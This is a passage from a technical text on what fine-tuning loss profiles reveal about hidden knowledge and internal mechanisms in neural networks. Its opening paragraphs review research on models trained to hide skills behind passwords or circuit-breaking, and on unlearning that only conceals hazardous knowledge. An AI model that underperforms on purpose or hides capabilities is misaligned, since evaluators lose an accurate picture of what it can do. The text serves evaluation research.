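The way the skill generalised is better evidence of elicitation than the speed of learning. Demonstrations from one easily recognisable group of problems restored performance on other groups. Fine-tuning on one hidden skill could also bring out others, including some behind different passwords, which a few demonstrations of the first skill could hardly have taught the model.

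Skills hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) later hid skills with a method based on circuit-breaking, which made them harder to elicit. Prompting still recovered the skills on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered them in programming. How easily a skill can be recovered therefore depends partly on how it was hidden, and a developer with an ordinary model doesn't know whether it has hidden skills or how they were hidden. All the models in these experiments had the skill being tested, so the results also cannot show how often a model without the skill would learn it just as quickly.

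### Facts that training could not have taught

Researchers studying unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, have often judged whether the knowledge was gone by how fast the model relearned it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that this test lacks a reliable baseline. If a model recovers its old accuracy after 50 training steps, nobody knows how many steps it would have needed if the knowledge had been gone. Some unlearning methods also deliberately slow down fine-tuning, so slow relearning doesn't show that the knowledge was removed.

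They replaced the speed test with one that uses independent facts. Suppose the council wants a model to forget which department looks after each of its 600 streets. After the unlearning, an attacker trains the model on the correct departments for 480 streets and tests it on the other 120. Knowing which department looks after Mill Lane does not help anyone guess which one looks after Station Road. If the model now gives the right answers for the 120 streets, the information must still have been in its weights after the unlearning. The attacker can train for as long as necessary, because training on the 480 streets cannot teach the model the departments for the other 120.

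Under Deeb and Roger's definition, a method has fully removed an answer if the mutual information between the model's final weights and that answer is zero. For example, if a method has fully removed the answer to whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, the final weights would not differ predictably had the true answer been the other year.

They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and hazardous knowledge about subjects such as biological weapons. They then trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. When the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact, this training recovered at least 88 per cent of the original accuracy on the facts from pretraining, which shows that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge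 rather than removed it.

This figure is a ratio of two accuracies and is not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored 70 per cent on questions with four options, random guessing would score 25 per cent and so "recover" 36 per cent. The 88 per cent figure is still far above that. A low figure would be harder to interpret, because the attack may have been too weak to recover what the weights contained.

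The same separation of seen from unseen examples would make EDL more informative, since EDL averages over both. In the coupon collector's model, training on some streets leaves the loss on unseen streets unchanged. A fall in that loss would therefore indicate that the model already had some information about those streets or had learned a general regularity, such as which department looks after most streets. This method works only for independent facts. A model that has just learned to multiply will also get new multiplications right, so success on new examples cannot distinguish a latent skill from a newly taught one.

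Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026), in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, checked whether a model knew each fact before training, then recorded how quickly it learned each one. The facts were the identifiers of medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia, a loss of coordination. They asked a Llama model with 8 billion weights for each identifier 50 times, sampling its answers at random according to its probabilities, and counted a fact as latent if at least one answer was right. They then fine-tuned an adapter on 800 terms for 20 epochs (passes through the data).

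The model learned latent facts after 2.9 epochs on average and the others after 11.4. After adjusting for how common the terms and identifiers were in the medical literature, the rate at which it learned latent facts was about 2.7 times the rate for the others. This is an average, because the ratio varied during training. Latent knowledge predicted learning speed more strongly than any other factor tested.

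Fast learning is much weaker evidence that a fact was already latent. By the end, the model had learned 98.4 per cent of the latent facts and 69.7 per cent of the others, according to one of the paper's figures. (The discussion gives 100 and 60 per cent, but the first pair fits the average learning times better.) These percentages imply that only about 60 of the 800 facts were latent. Around the fourth epoch, the model was learning about 10 per cent of the other facts per epoch, or about 70 facts, which is more than the total number of latent facts. Many of the facts it learned early were therefore not latent by the researchers' test.

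The test may have missed some weakly stored facts. If the model gives a correct identifier with probability 1 in 200 on each attempt, it has a 78 per cent chance of failing all 50 times. So some of the quickly learned facts in the second group may have been latent.

In a second experiment, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi trained the model on identifiers from another medical vocabulary and tested it on 379 held-out terms that it had initially got wrong. It got 22 of them right at some point during training, mostly from among the 40 or so terms with latent knowledge. As in the unlearning test, the model had not been shown these identifiers in training, so training must have made existing knowledge easier to reach. But the model also got 24 of the 43 identifiers it had known beforehand in this vocabulary wrong at least once during training. Accuracy alone cannot show whether it had lost these facts or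 merely stopped giving them.

### A thin layer over an old capability

Jain and colleagues examined this question in 2023 by looking inside small networks whose training they fully controlled. In their main experiment, they trained a network to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, occurred in a string of symbols. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so the network could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

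When the network had seldom practised counting b beforehand, this was essentially what it learned. It did well on new strings with the same regularity and badly on strings without it. It seemed to have lost the ability to count a. But when the fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, the researchers could restore that ability by removing 5 to 15 neurons, which made the network worse at its new task. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's from the network's internal activity. Jain and colleagues call the small added change a "wrapper" around the old capability.

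They also retrained the networks to count a, and compared their speed with that of a network that had been trained to count b but had never learned to count a. Networks whose pretraining had included plenty of practice with b recovered the old ability within 100 to 1,000 training steps. The others took about 3,000 steps, while the network that had never had the ability took 4,500 and needed a higher learning rate. A recovery time of 3,000 steps would be hard to interpret without this baseline, which tests of relearning usually lack. Even with it, the gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, and the neurons and the probe give clearer evidence that the ability had survived.

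A more realistic test used models that write short children's stories. The researchers trained models to write stories with features such as plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop using twists, and then trained them to use twists again. A control model had not been trained on any stories with twists before this last stage. Two of the other models began the stage with twists in 12 per cent of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps, they used twists in 56 and 44 per cent of their stories, compared with 31 per cent for the control. After 3,000 steps, the control had reached 81 per cent, about the same as most of the others.

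These differences suggest that the old capability survived, but nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each is probably based on only a few stories. The losses are stronger evidence, because in the models that had once written twists they fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

The results apply mainly to small networks and low learning rates. At a higher rate, fine-tuning sometimes weakened the old capability, and the probe became less accurate. For large language models, training a second copy without the capability is usually too expensive, so teaching a skill in advance, as *Bits That Count* does, is a useful substitute.

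The counting experiment also shows that inferring that something was "already there" can mislead even when the inference is correct. The network did have a relevant capability before fine-tuning, but it was counting a, not b. On test strings with the same regularity, its losses would be low whichever letter it counted, so finding out which one it counts requires strings that break the regularity.

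## Why the same losses can come from different mechanisms

The losses of Jain and colleagues' network on strings with exactly one more *b* than *a* were not enough to determine which letter it was counting. Code length, EDL and SDL are sums and differences of losses, so two runs with the same losses have the same value of each measure, whatever happens inside the models. A small example proves that two runs can have the same losses at every step even if their mechanisms differ.

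### Two cues that always agree

Suppose every letter carries two cues. It mentions either a pothole or a tree, and it arrives either through the council's website or by post. In all the council's training and test data, pothole letters arrive through the website and go to Roads, while tree letters arrive by post and go to Parks. We can code "pothole", "website" and "Roads" as +1, and "tree", "post" and "Parks" as −1.

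Models A and B are logistic regressions with one weight each. Model A reads only the word, and model B reads only the route. Each computes

p(Roads) = 1/(1 + e^(−wx))

where w is the model's weight and x is the cue it reads. The cue and the label always have the same sign, so the probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)) for every letter. Both weights start at 0. With a learning rate of 1 and the loss in nats, gradient descent adds 1 − p to the weight after each letter.

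| Letter | Weight before the update | Probability of the correct label | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.622 | 0.684 |
| 3 | 0.878 | 0.706 | 0.502 |
| New letters | 1.171 | 0.763 | 0.390 |

The code length is 2.19 bits and EDL is about 1.02 bits. The table applies to both models because the calculation doesn't depend on which cue a model uses. The two models' weights start equal, and equal weights produce equal losses and updates on each letter, so the weights stay equal for any number of letters, in any order and at any learning rate. The models therefore have the same information profile and the same SDL for any target.

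The two models disagree whenever the cues conflict. If a resident reports a fallen tree through the website, model A assigns Parks a probability of 0.763, while model B assigns Roads that probability. If the council's staff decide by the word, model A's loss on such letters is still 0.390 bits, but model B's is 2.08 bits. If one test letter in a hundred had conflicting cues, model B's test loss would rise only to 0.406 bits, a difference that a small test set could easily miss.

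The same result holds for more complex models. If we trained any network twice with the same random seed, giving it only the word in one run and only the route in the other, and coded both inputs the same way, the losses would again be identical.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, created a similar situation with small transformer language models that read the whole input. They trained the models on strings such as *aabb*, which follow two rules: the number of *a*'s equals the number of *b*'s, and no *a* comes after a *b*. They then gave the models prompts that already broke the second rule, such as *abaa*, and checked whether the completed strings still followed the first. Models trained in the ordinary way kept the numbers equal 43.7 per cent of the time, averaged over 20 runs. Two other models, trained with extra examples chosen to encourage or discourage this behaviour,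 reached the same minimal test loss but kept the numbers equal far more or far less often. Strings that break the second rule never occur in the test data, so the models' behaviour on them cannot affect the test loss.

### What different profiles prove

Although equal profiles don't establish that two models share a mechanism, different profiles can prove that the starting models differed. A run's losses depend on the starting model, the training data and their order, the algorithm with its random choices, and the test set. If two runs share everything but the starting model, and the hardware introduces no rounding differences, any difference in their losses must come from the starting models. This is true even if both models gave the same outputs for every possible input before fine-tuning, so comparing profiles can reveal a difference that no test of the models' initial behaviour could.

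Suppose model C has a separate weight for each cue and adds the two results. Both weights start at 0, so models A and C initially give each department a probability of 1/2 for every letter. But each training letter changes both of model C's weights, so its score rises faster. Its losses on the three letters are 1, 0.452 and 0.281 bits, its test loss is 0.203, and its EDL is 1.12 bits instead of 1.02. Here, the different profiles correctly reflect different mechanisms. But if we halve model C's learning rate, the sum of its weights follows model A's weight exactly and the profiles become identical. Model C would still give both departments a probability of 1/2 on letters with conflicting cues, unlike A or B.

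The proof shows that the starting models differed, but the difference may be unrelated to the mechanism. Suppose that a network multiplies the word by two weights in turn, v and then w. One copy starts with v = 1 and w = 0, and another with v = 2 and w = 0. The second is a rescaled version of the first, with v doubled and w halved. Both scores are zero for every letter.

The first letter adds v(1 − p) to w and leaves v unchanged, because the change in v is proportional to w, which is still 0. In the first copy, w becomes 0.5 and the score on a pothole letter is 0.5. In the second, w becomes 1 and the score is 2. If training stops there, the test losses are 0.684 and 0.183 bits, and EDL is 0.32 bits for the first copy and 0.82 for the second, even though both copies read the same cue and process it in the same way. Before attributing different profiles to different mechanisms, a researcher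 must therefore rule out differences of scale, for example by checking whether the gap remains across a range of learning rates.

Pretrained language models with nearly equal losses can also respond differently to further training. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) studied this by generating text from sources whose probabilities they knew, including random grammars and an existing language model, so they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained networks to predict a hidden word from the words around it until the loss was almost that low, then tested the networks on other tasks, such as identifying a grammatical category in a sentence.

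Accuracy on these tasks kept improving after the pretraining loss had levelled off. Larger models did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss. Models pretrained with an additional objective, designed to harm later performance without raising the loss, did worse than ordinary ones. The differences also appeared when the researchers froze the models and trained only a linear classifier on their internal activity, so how easily the weights could change does not fully explain them.

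Liu and colleagues point out that a large network can reproduce a smaller one exactly, by setting its extra weights to zero or by repeating the smaller network's weights. Training could have ended at such a copy, but it reached weights that transferred better. Reizinger and colleagues cite a difference of 10 per cent in accuracy after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found that the better models lay in flatter regions, where the loss rises less when the weights change slightly, and they prove that a standard form of gradient descent favours such regions once the loss is minimal. The experiments used simplified text, because it is too expensive to train on real text until the loss is near its minimum, and they measured accuracy rather than EDL. They are still good evidence that two models with equal pretraining losses may not be equally easy to fine-tune.

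### What a good profile excludes

Although losses cannot identify a mechanism, a low test loss can rule some out. A model that had only memorised whole letters and their labels would have no stored answer for a new letter, so it could at best use how often each department occurs. This gives an average loss of 2 bits for the mixture of departments in the first example of entropy. Memorising whole letters therefore cannot explain a loss of 0.2 bits on new letters. Memorising facts that recur in new letters, such as which department looks after each street, could still explain it.

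The same reasoning applies to a weak cue. Suppose the route predicts the department correctly for nine letters in ten, whether they arrive through the website or by post. Any mechanism that uses only the route has an expected loss of at least

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

so a reliably measured loss of 0.2 bits would show that the model uses something else. In the data for models A and B, the corresponding limit is zero for both cues, so even a perfect loss would exclude neither.

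These exclusions depend on the final test loss. A large EDL alone doesn't justify them, because the loss may fall a long way and still end above the limit.

### When equal outputs determine the final representations

Losses depend only on the probability a model assigns to each correct label. A stronger comparison would use the probabilities of all the labels for every possible input. Identifiability theory studies which properties of a model this complete information determines. It does not always determine the model's representations, since the counting and comparing networks in the introduction gave the same outputs for every input but had different representations.

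Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, calculated how much freedom remains in a simple case, a network that multiplies its input x by one matrix and then another:

output = W₂W₁x

For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden representation from W₁x to QW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. Doubling v and halving w was the simplest case. Braun and colleagues give an example in which a network learned the positions of several items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still gave the correct positions.

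Further requirements can remove much of this freedom. If the sum of the squared weights must be as small as possible, the training data determine how similar the hidden representations of any two items are, and the whole arrangement can only be rotated or reflected. Requiring robustness to random changes in the weights also limits the freedom, but requiring low error on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not. Braun and colleagues proved their results for linear networks and found similar behaviour in simulations of nonlinear ones.

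For language models, the best-known result concerns the last representation before the output. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models in which a network turns each input into a vector f(x) with M numbers, and each label has its own vector g(y). The score of a label, also called its logit, is the product f(x)·g(y), and the probabilities are

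p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / sum over all labels y′ of exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Most language models have this form, with tokens as the labels. The theorem, which goes back to earlier work, applies to two such models with the same M. If they assign the same probabilities to every label for every input, and one of them meets a condition called diversity, then their final representations differ only by an invertible linear transformation, f(x) = A f′(x), with the same matrix A for all inputs.

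The proof compares each label with one reference label y₀. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities gives

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If the two models give equal probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both. Diversity requires M labels whose differences g(y) − g(y₀) point in independent directions. These labels give M equations, enough to calculate f(x) from f′(x). The inputs' vectors must also span all M dimensions, which makes A invertible.

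The condition requires at least M + 1 labels. The counting and comparing networks had two hidden units and only two labels, "yes" and "no", so there was one equation for two unknowns. A classifier for the council's eight departments has at most seven equations, however many dimensions its final representation has. A language model usually has enough labels. Nielsen and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions.

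Even when the theorem applies, the two representations are only equal up to a linear transformation. A linear probe can read the same properties from both, but the distances between inputs may be very different. The theorem also doesn't cover earlier layers, for which Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability as an open problem.

### When the outputs are only close

Two trained models almost never assign exactly the same probabilities. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the mismatch penalty from the introduction for encoding labels drawn from one model's probabilities with a code based on the other's.

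Nielsen and colleagues prove that a small KL divergence between two models does not guarantee similar representations. The divergence can be arbitrarily small while the models' final representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. This result holds when there are at least M + 1 labels.

Suppose there are eight departments, and the first model has a two-dimensional final representation with the departments' label vectors equally spaced around a circle. The second model places the departments in the same order but moves three places around the circle each time instead of one, so neighbours in the first model are far apart in the second. Both models represent each letter by a vector of length 1 pointing towards the correct department. Because the two layouts use the same eight positions, the models give the correct department exactly the same probability.

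| Length of the label vectors | Probability of the correct department | Loss of both models in bits | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.903 | 0.147 | 1.97 |
| 20 | 0.994 | 0.008 | 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 0.0013 |

The KL divergence between the models comes from the probability they give to wrong departments. The first model gives most of this probability to the correct department's neighbours, which are different departments in the second model. As the label vectors get longer, this probability shrinks and the KL divergence approaches zero, but the letters' representations don't change. If the letters are spread evenly over the departments, the mean canonical correlation between the two sets of representations is zero, whereas it would be 1 if each set were a linear transformation of the other. The models' log losses are equal at every length, so comparing them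 would not distinguish the models even in the first row.

In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues lengthened the label vectors from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation stayed at or below 0.001.

They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final representations. One model placed trucks between cars and ships, while another placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This shows that models with nearly equal test losses can organise their final representations differently. The experiment does not illustrate the theorem directly, because the KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which is not small. Two dimensions are also unusually few, and in separate experiments on synthetic data,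 wider networks learned more similar representations.

Behaviour on rare inputs can differ for the same reason. Reizinger and colleagues consider in-context learning, in which a language model works out a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. They take a theoretical model of language in which this ability provably appears and construct a second distribution that gives the wrong answers after certain long prompts. Each long prompt is so improbable that these wrong answers add almost nothing to the KL divergence. Pretraining to a very low loss therefore does not by itself guarantee in-context learning.

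A different measure of closeness does constrain the representations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, compare the models' scores instead of their probabilities. They first shift the scores for each input so that they average zero, which doesn't affect the probabilities. The logit distance d is then defined by

d² = average over inputs of the sum over labels of (score in model 1 − score in model 2)²

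The logit distance gives equal weight to differences in the scores of very unlikely labels and likely ones. In the example with eight departments, it rises from 28 to 57 to 113 as the KL divergence falls.

The theorem is

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

where μ is the variance of the first model's scores in the weakest of the M directions in which they vary, and must be greater than zero. For the first eight-department model with label vectors of length 10, μ is 200. Any other two-dimensional model within a logit distance of about 4.5 must therefore have a mean canonical correlation of at least 0.95 with it. A further theorem extends the guarantee to probes. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model exactly, the smallest possible error of a linear probe on the other, measured as a KL divergence, is at most a constant times d².

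Nielsen and colleagues also show when a small KL divergence is enough. If neither model ever gives any label a probability below τ, and τ is less than 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 (ln τ)²/τ) × KL divergence in nats

The factor is usually very large. With eight labels and τ = 0.001, a KL divergence of 0.01 nats guarantees only that d² is below about 1,900. The limits on the scores already keep d² below about 1,530, so this bound rules nothing out. Language models often give tokens probabilities far below 0.001, which makes the factor even larger.

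They tested the practical effect with distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher's outputs. In one experiment, the teacher learned to identify 33 kinds of bird in synthetic images, along with attributes such as crest colour. Some students learned to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities for the 33 kinds, and others learned to match the teacher's scores for them.

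| Model | Accuracy on kinds of bird | Accuracy of a linear probe on attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |

Random guessing would give about 3 per cent on the attributes, so the students trained on KL divergence kept almost none of the information that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Their accuracy at identifying kinds of bird did not reveal this. However, the students trained on scores also ended with a smaller KL divergence from the teacher, so part of the difference may come from how well each kind of training worked rather than from the measure used.

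Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tested the method on language models. They note that other researchers have found linearly similar representations in models trained with ordinary log loss. The theorems about KL divergence show that large differences are possible, but not that they are common.

Anyone with two fine-tuned models can estimate their logit distance by running both on the same inputs and recording every label's score, but the losses used for EDL are not enough to do this. A small distance also doesn't show that the models reach their scores in the same way. For example, models A and B have a logit distance of zero on the council's letters, where the two cues always agree.

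## Trained networks that perform alike but work differently inside

The two-cue example proves that different mechanisms can produce identical losses, but an invented example cannot show whether ordinary training produces such cases. Several experiments compare trained networks that perform about equally well. The researchers matched the networks on measures ranging from accuracy on one task to the output for every possible input.

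### Two ways to add hours

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on modular addition, the kind we use for hours when we work out that three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Each network received two numbers from 0 to 58 and had to give their sum, minus 59 if the sum was 59 or more. One network was a standard one-layer transformer. In the other, the attention mechanism, which normally varies how much information comes from each input, always gave both inputs equal weight. Both networks correctly answered all the sums held out of training, and both arranged the 59 numbers in circles in their internal activity.

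The standard network used a method that earlier researchers had found in similar networks, known as the Clock. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, it would add 10 and 3 as follows:

1. Place each number on a circle, with 30° between neighbours. The number 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.
2. Add the angles. The result is 390°, which is the same position as 30°.
3. Give each possible answer a score that is higher the closer the answer is to that position. The answer at 30° is 1.

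The network stores positions as coordinates, so the second step requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other. Attention makes this possible. The network with constant attention used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues call the Pizza:

1. Place each number on the circle as before.
2. Average the two points. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction 15°, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge.
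3. Double the direction, which gives 30°, and score the answers as before.

The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195°. Doubling this gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, so the answer is the same. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the areas closest to that line look like two opposite slices of a pizza. Because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, the network can double the direction using only absolute values, which its ordinary units can compute.

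If neighbouring numbers on a circle are an angle w apart, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, cos(w(a + b − c)) is 1, so the Clock gives it the same score whatever the inputs are. The Pizza gives it a lower score when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. If they are exactly opposite, as 1 and 7 are on a 12-hour clock, their midpoint is at the centre and has no direction. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles that arrange the numbers differently, so that numbers far apart on one circle are closer on another. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8 per cent with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to get every sum right.

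Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the methods apart. The first is how much the correct answer's score varies among pairs of inputs the same distance apart, relative to its variation over all pairs. This was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock. The second is how similarly a score responds to small changes in the two inputs' internal positions. The Pizza adds the inputs first, so changing either has the same effect, while in the Clock the effect of changing one input depends on the other. The average similarity was 0.99 for the Pizza network and 0.33 for the Clock.

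They also trained networks with intermediate strengths of attention. Among those that reached full accuracy and used circles, the method changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as attention became stronger, although some networks seemed to mix the two. Only about a third of the one-layer networks used circles.

The Clock and the Pizza can be equally accurate but have different losses. Suppose each method uses a single 12-hour circle and multiplies its scores by 20 before converting them to probabilities. The Clock then gives the correct answer a probability of 0.88 for every pair, a loss of 0.19 bits. The Pizza gets both 0 + 1 and 10 + 3 right, but its loss is 0.20 bits on the first and 1.11 bits on the second. Using several circles would reduce this difference but might not remove it. Someone who knew what pattern to look for could therefore distinguish the methods by their losses on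 individual sums, but adding the losses up would hide the pattern.

### One algorithm or two?

Two replies argue that the Clock and the Pizza are less different than they seem. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe both as versions of one procedure, based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. For example, if a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, there are 13 candidates. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10.

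The networks do something similar without exact remainders. On each circle, a unit responds to a group of numbers that lie close together. One circle leaves several plausible answers, but different circles group the numbers differently, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for the correct answer to stand out clearly grows only logarithmically with the number of hours.

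McCracken and colleagues tested this account on Clock and Pizza transformers and on simpler networks without attention. In the first layer of all three types, most units' activity was close to the sum of two waves, one for each input. When they replaced the units of the simpler networks with fitted waves, accuracy stayed at 100 per cent in many configurations. On a 66-hour clock, the networks also tended to use circles that matched divisors of 66, as in the exact theorem. The researchers accept that the detailed circuits can differ, and compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently.

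Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the two types of network share a representation. They analysed, as a group, all the first-layer units that used the same circle. In Clock and Pizza networks, including two that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the activity for all pairs of inputs formed a disc, as a set of midpoints would. In networks that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their positions, the activity needed four dimensions and formed a torus, the surface of a ring. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock as originally described does not occur naturally.

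Their appendix makes this conclusion look too strong. They recalculated the similarity measure for many networks and compared its distribution in the two types of network using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two distributions match. The result was 0.775, which they call a very strong difference, although the measure could not classify every network correctly. They also concluded that attention does some multiplication, because a few first-layer units in the Clock networks responded directly to the sum of the inputs. There is good evidence that most of the first layer has the same geometry in both types, but they still process their inputs somewhat differently.

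Networks can also share an algorithm and differ in how many units carry it out. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks on a 31-hour clock, with 256 units in each of two hidden layers. In ordinary training, some units receive much weaker learning signals than others and end up with very small output weights. The researchers rescaled the signals in the first layer so that every unit's was equally strong. If a is the size of a unit's output weights, the effective number of units is

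(sum of a)² / (sum of a²)

This measure equals 256 if all the units have equally large weights, and 1 if only one unit has any weight. It was about 154 after ordinary training and 254 after training with equal signals. Another measure, based on how much the correct answer's score changed when the researchers removed each unit, rose from 42 to 80 per cent of its maximum. The training losses were within a few per cent of each other, but accuracy on held-out sums was 99.8 per cent after ordinary training and 97.6 per cent after training with equal signals. Both kinds of network used the same calculation with circles and waves.

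The networks with equal signals were more robust when the researchers deleted units at random. The others learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using units that addition had left nearly unused. Fine-tuning both kinds of network on subtraction would therefore probably give different information profiles, even though both started with the same algorithm for addition. The faster networks' lower EDL would come from their spare units rather than from better knowledge of arithmetic.

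Whether two networks have different mechanisms depends on how finely we describe the steps. Clock and Pizza networks both narrow down the answer by combining several circles, but the distance between the inputs affects their scores differently. Sager and colleagues' networks share the same calculation but divide it among different numbers of units. The right level of detail depends on the question. Knowing the general procedure is enough to determine whether a network calculates sums or has memorised them. We need its scores to predict which sums it is most likely to get wrong, and we need to know how the work is divided among its units to predict how damage will affect it.

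### The same picture from different parts

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that produce the same output for every possible input. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it on every position draws a picture. Drawing each hidden unit's activity in the same way shows how the network builds up the picture.

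Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, an online experiment in which visitors chose pictures they liked and a program bred variations of them. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network without changing what it computes. They then used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull.

The drawings of the hidden units showed that the evolved network built the skull from regular patterns that it reused, while the trained network's units were disorganised. Kumar and colleagues call this disorganisation a fractured entangled representation. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept in several separate pieces, and entangled if changing one feature also changes unrelated ones. For example, the units that control hair colour in an image generator might also alter the trees in the background. When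 the researchers varied single weights, less disorganised networks produced more coherent variations of their pictures.

The two networks draw the same skull, so their losses are equal on any set of pixels. However, the evolved network has no information profile for the skull to compare with the other network's, because nobody trained it on the skull's pixels.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that large language models may have the same problem, which could make them worse at generalising, creative work and learning new things. This hypothesis rests on a rough analogy between all the pixels of one picture and all the answers a language model could give, but nobody can draw every unit's response to every possible text.

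This result may not carry over to language models. A network trained on every pixel of one picture never receives an unseen input, so a patchwork of special cases works as well as a general rule. A language model trained on varied text benefits more from reusing what it learns. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of gradient descent, because people selected the evolved network's ancestors for other pictures. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and suspect that training towards a single fixed target may cause the patchwork, whatever the method.

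The evidence on whether language models have unified or fractured representations is mixed. The Golden Gate Bridge state in Claude 3 Sonnet is a unified representation, but Beckmann and Queloz's "motley mix" of mechanisms resembles the fractured kind. The skull experiment is strong evidence that identical outputs can come from very different internal organisation, but it gives little support for conclusions about how language models are organised.

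### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can produce similar performance in different ways. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compares LoRA adapters with full fine-tuning. In its cleanest comparison, RoBERTa, a small language model, reached equivalent accuracy with both methods on six text classification tasks.

They compared the weight matrices by splitting each one into simple parts:

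W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part turns one pattern of incoming activity, v, into an outgoing pattern, u, with a strength set by the number σ. The patterns are called singular vectors, and the numbers are called singular values. The u's are all at right angles to one another, and so are the v's. The parts with the largest singular values have the most influence on what the matrix does.

Shuttleworth and colleagues took the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in a tuned matrix and compared each one with every singular vector of the original matrix. They called a tuned vector an intruder dimension if its highest similarity to any original vector was below a chosen threshold. A vector can be unlike all the original ones by containing a little of each. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of 4,096 singular vectors has a similarity of only 1/64, or about 0.016,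 to each of them.

Adapters regularly introduced intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning almost never did and mostly made small changes to the strongest existing parts. In versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 that other researchers had tuned on code and mathematics, adapters introduced intruder dimensions up to at least rank 256. A rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics introduced none and looked much like full fine-tuning. A rank-8 adapter can add at most eight new patterns to a matrix, so low rank probably contributes to the effect. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruder dimensions, and changing the adapter's random starting values made no difference.

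Different weights can compute the same function, so new singular vectors alone do not show that the tuned models work differently. The evidence that they do comes from forgetting. Shuttleworth and colleagues measured forgetting in RoBERTa by the loss on text like its pretraining data. When they reduced the singular values of the intruder dimensions after training, this loss fell considerably, while accuracy on the new task hardly changed. Reducing other singular values did not help in this way. Because they changed part of the network and observed the effect, this is much better evidence than a correlation would be.

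Intruder dimensions cannot be the only cause of forgetting, because fully fine-tuned models had none and usually forgot more than the adapters. Adapters with nearly the same task accuracy but different learning rates or scaling forgot very different amounts, and some forgot more than fully fine-tuned models. The settings that generalised best produced the fewest intruder dimensions. When the researchers tuned a model on several tasks in succession, intruder dimensions accumulated, and the adapters tended to forget more of the earlier tasks.

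EDL does not reflect any of this, because its training and test losses are measured on the new task. Two councils could tune the same model with different methods and get the same EDL and equally good letter sorting, yet their models could have lost different amounts of their other abilities.

### Code lengths that predicted a shortcut

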